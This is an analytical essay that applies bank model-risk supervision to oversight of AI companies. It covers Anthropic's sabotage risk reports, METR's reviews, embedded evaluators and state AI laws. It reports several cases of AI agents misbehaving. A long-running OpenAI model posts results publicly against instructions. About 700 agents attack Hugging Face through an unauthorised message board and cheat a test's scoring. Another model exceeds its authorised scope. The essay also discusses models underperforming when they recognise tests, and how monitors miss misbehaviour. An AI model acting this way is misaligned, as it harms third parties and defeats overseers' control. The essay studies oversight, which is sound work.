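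One component, "Model Risk Management Extensions", partly brings back what the agencies excluded in April. According to Morrison Foerster, certain model risk principles may be instructive for AI, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to how consequential a system is, how quickly it changes and how much the bank depends on outside suppliers. Elsewhere in the framework, the OCC says that uses with serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. This implies that a bank may accept less independence for minor uses.

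The main technical difficulty is that a validation describes a system at one point in time. A vendor's update or new prompts can make it out of date, as Steptoe notes. Some language models also answer the same question differently on different days even when nothing has changed, so a single correct answer proves little. A bank can manage much of this by keeping a fixed set of private test questions and running them several times after every change. This requires the vendor to tell the bank about its changes, so the framework treats notice of changes as part of managing vendors.

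For testing, the National Law Review lists red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and the use of one language model to judge another. Using a model as the judge makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but a person should grade at least a sample, particularly if both models come from the same vendor.

The component closest to effective challenge is "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". The National Law Review reports that auditors or other challengers may need to do more frequent or more substantial work on systems that have serious consequences, change rapidly or are highly autonomous. This is sensible, but it is mainly about how much checking to do. Few auditors have tried to trick an AI agent into making a payment, so a bank that relied on them alone could have fully independent challengers who lack the skills to test the system well.

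### What force the framework has

The OCC's framework is weaker than ordinary guidance. It sets no expectations for banks, and examiners may not expect a bank to use it even to assess itself, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most of its advice is phrased as what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners are also not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, an AI agent paying the wrong people is an operational risk, as it would be if a clerk made the same mistake.

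Still, a bank that knows which questions an examiner is likely to ask has good reason to prepare answers, as the law firms all tell their clients. The framework mainly concerns national banks because it is for OCC examiners, but the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, issued its own AI framework in September 2026.

The new standard for MRAs limits what examiners can do about an unsatisfactory answer. According to Crowell & Moring, neither a departure from the framework nor a possible future violation of law is enough to justify an MRA, although a serious enough financial risk can be. Suppose a bank plans to launch a customer assistant that misstates fees in 2% of its tests. If no customer has used it yet, the bank has not broken a consumer law, and the errors may not threaten its finances. The examiner can raise the concern but probably cannot require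 the bank to fix the assistant. Once the assistant misleads customers, the bank may have violated the law, and the examiner can act.

### Was the old guidance worth keeping?

The main argument for the change is that the old approach was too burdensome. According to PYMNTS, OCC head Jonathan Gould told senators in 2025 that since 2008 regulators had "at times tried to eliminate rather than manage risk", affecting innovation and the cost of credit. He described the October measures as relief from unproductive requirements.

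Reviewing every model annually can waste effort. A hypothetical bank with 400 models, each taking three days to review, would spend 1,200 days a year on reviews, even if only 100 of the models matter much. If it reviewed the other 300 every three years, the total would fall to 600 days, and the validators could spend six more days a year on each important model. This would probably uncover more serious faults than confirming every year that a minor model had not changed.

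This works only if the bank knows which models are important and notices when that changes. The change can be quick, as when JPMorgan's credit portfolio tripled in size in three months. The 2026 guidance rightly asks banks to monitor the conditions under which a minor model might become material. But the annual review, though crude, protected against banks forgetting to check, and it did not depend on anyone's judgement of materiality.

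Supporters can also say that the old approach produced a lot of paperwork and did not prevent the failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank. But JPMorgan accepted very little back-testing and SVB did none on its interest-rate models, both important departures from the 2011 guidance. The guidance included the right practices, but nobody with enough influence insisted on them, and looser wording does not solve that problem.

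The opinion piece in American Banker objected that the April guidance did not specify what should replace the old expectations for generative and agentic AI. It predicted that examiners would still ask a bank how it tests such systems and who challenges them, so banks would still need answers, though they were freer to choose them. It compared the situation to Enron, Arthur Andersen and WorldCom, which all had controls on paper that were not designed to challenge anyone. This comparison partly supports the agencies, who can cite the same companies as evidence that rigour matters more than structure. The OCC's framework has since given national banks a fair idea of what examiners will ask, but not of which answers would be good enough.

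A more serious objection is that the new standards make examiners prove a risk before they can require a bank to measure it. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has never tested the main assumption in a material model. The best evidence for an MRA would come from that missing test. The examiner could run it, but would need the bank's data and a lot of time. The European Central Bank's extra capital requirements handled this better because they gave banks a strong reason to produce the missing evidence quickly.

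## Internal and outside review at Anthropic and OpenAI

An OCC examiner who doubts a bank's account of its AI can ask for the records and inspect the system. AI companies have no resident examiners. Outsiders usually need an invitation from the company to check a system it is still building or uses only internally, and the company decides what they can examine.

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, to criticise its written claims about the safety of its models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on another company. In September 2026 both companies promised to station outside reviewers on their premises, and by late November Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise.

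### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

A model could harm the company that built it from the inside, for example by spoiling its safety research. Anthropic calls this sabotage, and in October 2025 it published an assessment of the models it had already deployed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimates a very low but not fully negligible risk that these models would act on their own, in ways their developers did not intend, and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

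The report covered internal and customer use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also claimed to cover future models within a stated scope. A bank might similarly save work by letting one validation cover small updates to a model. But someone has to decide whether a new model is within the scope, and its developers have an incentive to decide that it is.

Two Anthropic employees who had not helped write the report reviewed it, METR reviewed it separately, and Anthropic published both reviews. Banks rarely publish their validators' criticisms. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages mattered.

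METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But it had to accept many of Anthropic's answers without verifying them, and it warned that its methods would not work against a company that tried to manipulate the review. JPMorgan's Model Review Group had a similar weakness in 2012, when it relied on test results from the office whose model it was reviewing. A review that depends on the company's honesty can still catch unintentional mistakes, which may be most of the mistakes a company makes.

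Anthropic wrote a new report in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version of 3 March. For the second review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also had its own measurements of how long a task several Claude models could complete, which gave it some evidence about the models' abilities that did not come from Anthropic.

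In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's broader Risk Report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. The review disagreed with Anthropic about how well calibrated a survey was and how to treat AI that speeds up research but cannot yet fully automate it.

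Both objections could change the result. A bank's validator would have wanted to back-test the survey. If respondents had said a year ago that a task was beyond the next model, and that model then did it, their latest answers would deserve less weight.

A test for full automation can miss a large increase in the speed of research. Suppose AI lets 100 researchers do the work of 400, but every project still needs a person. The research isn't fully automated, so it doesn't meet the threshold. Yet a company that expected to have three years to prepare for much more capable models would have nine months.

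Anthropic revised its reports during these reviews. METR expected the public versions to resemble the revisions it had seen, and it promised to review them again if they differed in a way that affected its opinions. METR followed up on promised changes better than JPMorgan's reviewers had, although the changes it checked were to a report's wording rather than to how a model worked.

The reviews also came late. Customers had been using Claude Opus 4 for about five months when the pilot report appeared, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR published its reviews in March. US bank supervisors had wanted banks to start validating a model before first using it. A review after launch can improve the written argument and inform decisions about the next model, but by then it is much harder to stop the current one.

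METR's incentives were reasonably good. It is a nonprofit, and its policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. But Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else next time, so METR had some reason to stay on good terms. The internal reviewers had a more obvious conflict of interest, since they were criticising their colleagues' work and Anthropic paid their salaries. Both groups were clearly competent, but their influence is harder to see because the changes METR described were to Anthropic's reports. There would have been better evidence of influence if Anthropic had delayed or restricted a model because a reviewer objected.

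### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI has a clearer example of stopping a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had begun limited, monitored internal use when it noticed behaviour that its tests had not revealed, and it suspended access to the model. In one case, the model had instructions to post some results only on the company's internal Slack, but it also published them on a public website.

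OpenAI found the problem itself before it caused serious harm. It quickly took down the public post, but this could not undo the disclosure, because other people had already used the results in their own entries to a public competition. The same mistake could have been serious if it had involved a customer's data or dangerous software.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step seems acceptable. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

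The people who saw the failures were evidently competent enough to recognise them, and they or someone above them had the authority to stop the model. OpenAI does not say in its account who gave the order. OpenAI also had a fairly strong incentive to act, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a nuisance to the researchers who use it.

OpenAI's evidence for restarting was weaker than its case for stopping. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. If it had replayed 20 sessions without missing anything serious, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI had also learned from these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the replay could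 not replace a test on later data.

OpenAI reported seeing no serious evasion in the several weeks since the restart. This is closer to a proper back-test, though it covers only what the monitor or a user noticed. Some of the severity ratings are also debatable. One "low-severity" case was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but a risk manager would probably rate the command by the damage it could have done.

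OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Like traders with a VaR limit, users will complain about needless interruptions but not about missed warnings. OpenAI says it has not weakened the safeguards, but it gave no figures for either kind of error. An outside reviewer could settle whether the safeguards have weakened by testing successive versions of the monitor on the same recorded sessions.

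### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day it published that account, OpenAI discovered a much worse failure. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The attack had lasted from 11 to 13 July, ending a week before OpenAI learned of its own part. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July.

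OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. It had the authority to stop the test at any time, but that authority was useless until somebody realised what the agents were doing. Monitoring a limited internal deployment does not help if the dangerous activity happens in a test.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary under the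 same title, adds that the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get their cheating accepted.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If all three had spent eight hours reading on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the agents' messages and files. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, and the investigators had little time to check them.

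According to Greenblatt, OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. The web version of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the period from 26 June. The extra days were valuable because an inquiry that starts when the trouble becomes obvious can easily miss its cause. The investigators also stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, which helps readers judge how much the missing material matters.

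The investigation mainly covered what the agents did and why. METR later said a fuller one should examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause, The Decoder reported. METR thought this could take weeks or months. Investigators also could not learn much from six days with the agents' records about whether OpenAI staff were under the kind of pressure that emails revealed at JPMorgan.

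The investigators were well qualified. Earlier in the year, METR had studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that became its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Like the European Central Bank's inspectors, METR could therefore compare one company with another.

Their influence over OpenAI is uncertain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the attack, together with early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. By 18 August, eight days before METR's report came out, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators may have told OpenAI some of their findings earlier, but the attack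 was probably enough to cause the pause.

In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these claims. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, so this one may produce the kind of evidence the Senate had about JPMorgan.

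### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the tests. This time OpenAI found the problem before customers could use the model. Its decision to give up a launch that would have earned money is better evidence that internal review has influence than any organisation chart.

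It is only one decision, though, and OpenAI made it under unusual pressure. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, another public failure would have been very damaging, so caution was also in its commercial interest. A better test would be a similar decision made when there had been no recent incident and a competitor was about to launch.

Outside review of a test result is more useful when a model passes than when a company uses the result to hold back its own product, since the company has little reason to invent a fault. OpenAI's executives also decided only against a public release. A company's own researchers may still be able to use a model that customers can't buy, and an agent that exceeds its authority can do damage inside the company too.

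### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside reviewers in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing them to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

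Embedded reviewers could see problems that testing a finished model cannot reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports it.

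Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the partnership gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things a reviewer needs.

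That update, dated 15 October, announced a more convincing arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. No other reviewer has this much access. Reviewers in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

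OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
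|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools like those of Anthropic's own risk staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | As a colleague working on the same risks would | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with others | Approved researchers |
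| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, agreed categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a useful safeguard because a refusal will at least embarrass OpenAI somewhat.

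Of the other two reviewers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI, which admits that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He considers all four groups credible and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

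The rules on talking to staff may be the most serious restriction. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help reviewers find their blind spots, and complained that no reviewer can read OpenAI's Slack. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent mistakes, since one employee may misunderstand what another team does. But if an employee says that managers ignored a warning, OpenAI, which employs those managers, decides whether to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it did.

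In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their explanation, and an outsider can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason, an employee who read about the dismissals may now hesitate to tell a reviewer something awkward. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak.

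OpenAI answers that this kind of assessment has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that reviewers can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. Anthropic compares its embedded reviewers to the examiners whom supervisors keep at large banks. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replied that six people cannot audit a company of this kind. If each works 1,800 hours a year, METR's six reviewers will spend 10,800 hours a year at Anthropic, less than half of what the Federal Reserve's supervisors spent on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022.

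The comparison with bank examiners fails in a more important way, because examiners can require a bank to correct a problem. METR can tell Anthropic about a fault and then tell the public, but only Anthropic can stop or restrict the model. Publicity can be a strong sanction, as it was for Citigroup when the Federal Reserve publicly objected to its capital plan, but it is slow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, give the company time to fix a finding before the assessor publishes it. This is sensible if publication would help an attacker. But if a company has 90 days to respond and replaces its internal model every 60 days, the public will learn about the fault only after the company has stopped using the model.

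OpenAI's terms also let Transluce take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, including findings about internal-only models, which Transluce cannot publish. For those models, Transluce's influence will depend on whether the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's executives.

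## Applying the bank approach to AI used inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. But even if the true figures were half as large, Anthropic would still rely on an in-house system for work that shapes its future models.

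*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph about AI agents at financial institutions, starts from the 2011 bank guidance. It describes model risk management as a discipline for any organisation that lets models make important decisions and has to bear the consequences of their errors. AI companies let models make such decisions, but others bear some of the consequences, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Others also bore some of the consequences of Silicon Valley Bank's errors, so this doesn't set AI companies apart from banks.

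A hypothetical AI company can illustrate what the bank approach would involve. Its coding agent writes the software that trains new models and runs experiments on them. The agent makes 2,000 changes a day to the company's code, most without a person's approval.

### Listing the agent and ranking its work

A bank relies on owners to report their models for its inventory. An AI company can also check what owners report, because its agents run on computers it controls and can leave a record whenever they log in or use a tool. Suppose the coding agent's owner lists it as a tool for writing training software, but the records show that three teams also let it decide which experiments to stop early. The validators never tested it for that job and would not have learned about it from the owner's entry.

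Deciding what an entry should describe is harder. A credit model is a set of formulas, but the agent consists of an AI model, written instructions, some tools and permission to use them. Without changing the AI model, the company could make the agent much more dangerous by letting it change who has access to what, so the entry needs to include the permissions. It should also name every other system that runs on the same AI model. If the company's code-review agent also uses that model, one fault could affect both the code and the review, much as one bad forecast of house prices can distort several of a bank's models.

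The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will soon require large AI developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The act lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts as items to disclose. It doesn't list an inventory of internal systems, but the state can ask for more information, so it could request one.

The company also has to decide which of the agent's work matters most. The OCC's illustrative tiers for banks put code assistance at the bottom and changes to internal code near the top, but the coding agent does so many things that the company should rank each change rather than the whole agent. A change to the layout of a chart needs hardly any checking, while a change to the training software can affect every model trained afterwards. Changes to the software that monitors the agents probably deserve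 the highest rank, since one bad change there could hide all later bad changes.

### Testing the agent before anyone relies on it

Apollo Research argued in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that governance of this internal use seemed absent. Apollo worried that a company might use a misaligned system (one with aims its developers did not intend) to do AI research and lose control of it, or that a company could gain great power without outsiders noticing. A check that starts when the model goes on sale would come too late in both cases, so the bank approach of validating a model before its first use fits this problem better.

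*California SB 53* (2025) goes some way in this direction. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". But the law does not define "extensively", and the company chooses its own tests. The law also counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report about a model it keeps for its own staff.

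At the invented company, validators could copy the code to isolated computers and have the agent repeat 300 old tasks that already have good solutions. They would include some tasks that the agent can finish faster by exceeding its permissions, such as by editing a test that its code should pass. If the agent did well, the company would let it propose changes for people to approve, and later let it make minor changes by itself. This gradual approach resembles the temporary exceptions in the 2011 guidance.

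These tests are weaker evidence than a bank's would be. A credit model gives the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose regular outside audits of the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect more capable AI systems to be more likely to perform badly on purpose when it suits them. Validators can make the tests look more like ordinary work, but they can't be sure the agent won't recognise them.

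An agent also acts, whereas most bank models only produce estimates. When the invented bank doubted its default model's forecasts for self-employed borrowers, it could double the forecasts and keep lending. A company worried that a coding agent will delete the wrong data has no forecast to adjust. It can only limit what the agent may do, or have a person approve its actions first.

Back-testing helps with common mistakes, since a faulty change usually breaks something and the company can count how often. It helps very little with rare disasters. If disasters happen at random and a company has had none for three months, the true rate could still be as high as one a month, at 95% confidence. A clean record with an old model may also be a poor guide to its replacement, so a company that changes models every few months never builds up much evidence.

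Near misses are more informative than failures because there are more of them. Suppose the agent tries to use a permission it doesn't have about 40 times a month, and then 90 times in the month after an update. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the validators can investigate the increase. Brundage and colleagues also draw on aviation, where near misses often give early warning of a failure. Employees will soon stop reporting near misses if the company punishes every one. Brundage and colleagues want the people who report safety problems to have structural independence and protection from retaliation.

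If the AI company updates its agent every two weeks, an annual review like the one in the 2011 guidance covers only one version in 26. The guidance also expects banks to validate material changes before using them, which is more useful here. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that each audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. The company could make its approval of the coding agent lapse whenever someone replaces the AI model or adds a permission. The old version would keep running until the validators had tested the new one. The company would have to pay for frequent tests, but it could automate many of them, unlike a bank validating a model of five-year losses.

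### Who challenges the agent, and who can stop it

Most people who work with the coding agent have a reason to like it. The team that built it wants others to use it, and the researchers who use it want their experiments finished. Like traders with a VaR limit, they will mostly complain when the agent gets in their way. The company could follow the 2011 guidance and tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their criticism. This would help less if the reviewers also owned company shares and expected faster research to raise the share price.

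Competent reviewers are scarce because the people most likely to find a subtle fault in training software are those who write it, and AI companies already employ many of them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. This would reduce conflicts of interest but, at least at first, would also reduce the number of available reviewers. Inside a company, managers could borrow reviewers from other teams, as the Federal Reserve did for its stress-test models. Researchers from a team that doesn't use the agent would have the skills to criticise it and less to lose from a bad result.

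Even an independent reviewer may depend on the AI under review. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, left much of their analysis to AI agents. A reviewer who asks the coding agent's own AI model whether a change is safe is like a bank that benchmarks a model against a copy of the same model, because the two will often agree even when both are wrong.

The reviewers also need the power to restrict the agent, and that power becomes harder to use as the company relies on the agent more. If the agent writes 5% of the code, a reviewer can stop it for a week and few people will mind, but if it writes 80%, the company could lose four-fifths of its output until people or an older system take over. Managers will want much stronger evidence before they agree to that. Companies can restrict a model despite this pressure, as OpenAI did when it suspended access to a long-running model, but that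 model was still in limited use.

Reviewers can more easily get a narrow restriction, such as one that stops the agent from changing monitoring software but lets it write everything else. The company could also keep the agent's previous version ready and switch to it for one day each month, to check that the switch works and see what is lost by switching. To discourage delay, it could imitate the European Central Bank, which made banks hold extra capital until they had repaired a faulty model. The owner of an agent with an overdue repair might lose a tenth of the team's computing power until the reviewers confirmed the repair.

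The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. According to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will "empower an internal team" to ensure that its controls work and that someone fixes any problems. This promise of influence is a good start, but it leaves open whether the team could stop a model over the objections of the people who need it, and how the company would pay and promote the team's members.

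### Audits of the reviewers

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, first circulated in 2022, that they copy the banks' three lines of defence. He thought this would expose risks that nobody was responsible for. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that internal auditors who report directly to the board could find ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He admitted that this might not be enough, but considered it an obvious first step.

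At the invented company, internal auditors would check the work of the people who oversee the agent. They might take 50 changes that a reviewer approved and compare the time each approval took with the length of the code. A reviewer who approved 600 lines in 20 seconds could not have read them, so that approval would not count as a check. The auditors would also check that the inventory matches the access records and that approvals lapsed when they should have. These checks don't require an auditor who can write training software, which helps when such people are scarce.

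State lawmakers have concentrated on outside audits. California's and New York's laws require a developer only to describe how it uses third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits of large developers, every year from 2028.

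The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, addresses all three conditions for effective challenge to some degree. For competence, the auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. For incentives, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. (Anthropic's partnership with Accenture might be a borderline case of a financial interest.) The auditor also sees unredacted documents and assesses whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for its controls. The bill is weakest on influence, because the auditor can only recommend changes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

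The audit is also limited to checking whether a developer followed its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out. Suppose the invented company writes in its framework that staff "may" examine important changes by the coding agent. The auditor will find that the company complied, even if staff examined none. If the framework instead requires a person to approve every change to the monitoring software, the auditor can look for changes that nobody approved.

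A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million the first time a large developer breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Even for the smallest company the act classes as large, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue, so the money alone probably won't lead companies to write vague frameworks, though the publicity might. The act partly counters the incentive to be vague by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law leaves out.

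The White House accord adds two more layers of review, an independent outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone below it. Together with the companies' controls and the internal team, these layers are close to Schuett's proposal and to the arrangement at banks. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

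The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also spreads responsibility for risk over several levels. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists them as a supervisory body such as the board, the executives, the operational teams, and internal and external assurance providers "if available", which suggests that a company without such providers can leave that level empty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless considers the chapter far stricter than current industry practice.

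The people who led the drafting of the chapter explain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the underlying obligations apply to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. It is therefore less clear whether those obligations cover the coding agent if its AI model never leaves the company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go well beyond checking a framework and examine internal use, security and how a company makes safety decisions, because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, which includes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report. At the next level, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, they could rule out serious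 deception, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if its proposals were adopted. The paper does acknowledge the risks of auditors depending on a few big clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts. Auditors of leading AI companies would be in the same position because there are only a few such companies. The paper calls for other ways of paying auditors, and for rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

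### Reports to governments instead of examiners

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York and Illinois, developers need the state's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months. The summaries are confidential, which should make companies more candid. But an official reading them, unlike a bank examiner, depends on what the company decided to assess. The coding agent, which is updated every two weeks, would go through about six versions between quarterly summaries.

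The laws also cover only very large harms. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the coding agent spoiled a month of safety research or leaked the data of a thousand customers, the company might not have to report it. The 2011 guidance defined model risk much more broadly. One requirement in the state laws is closer to that breadth. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. They must report it even if nobody was harmed, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

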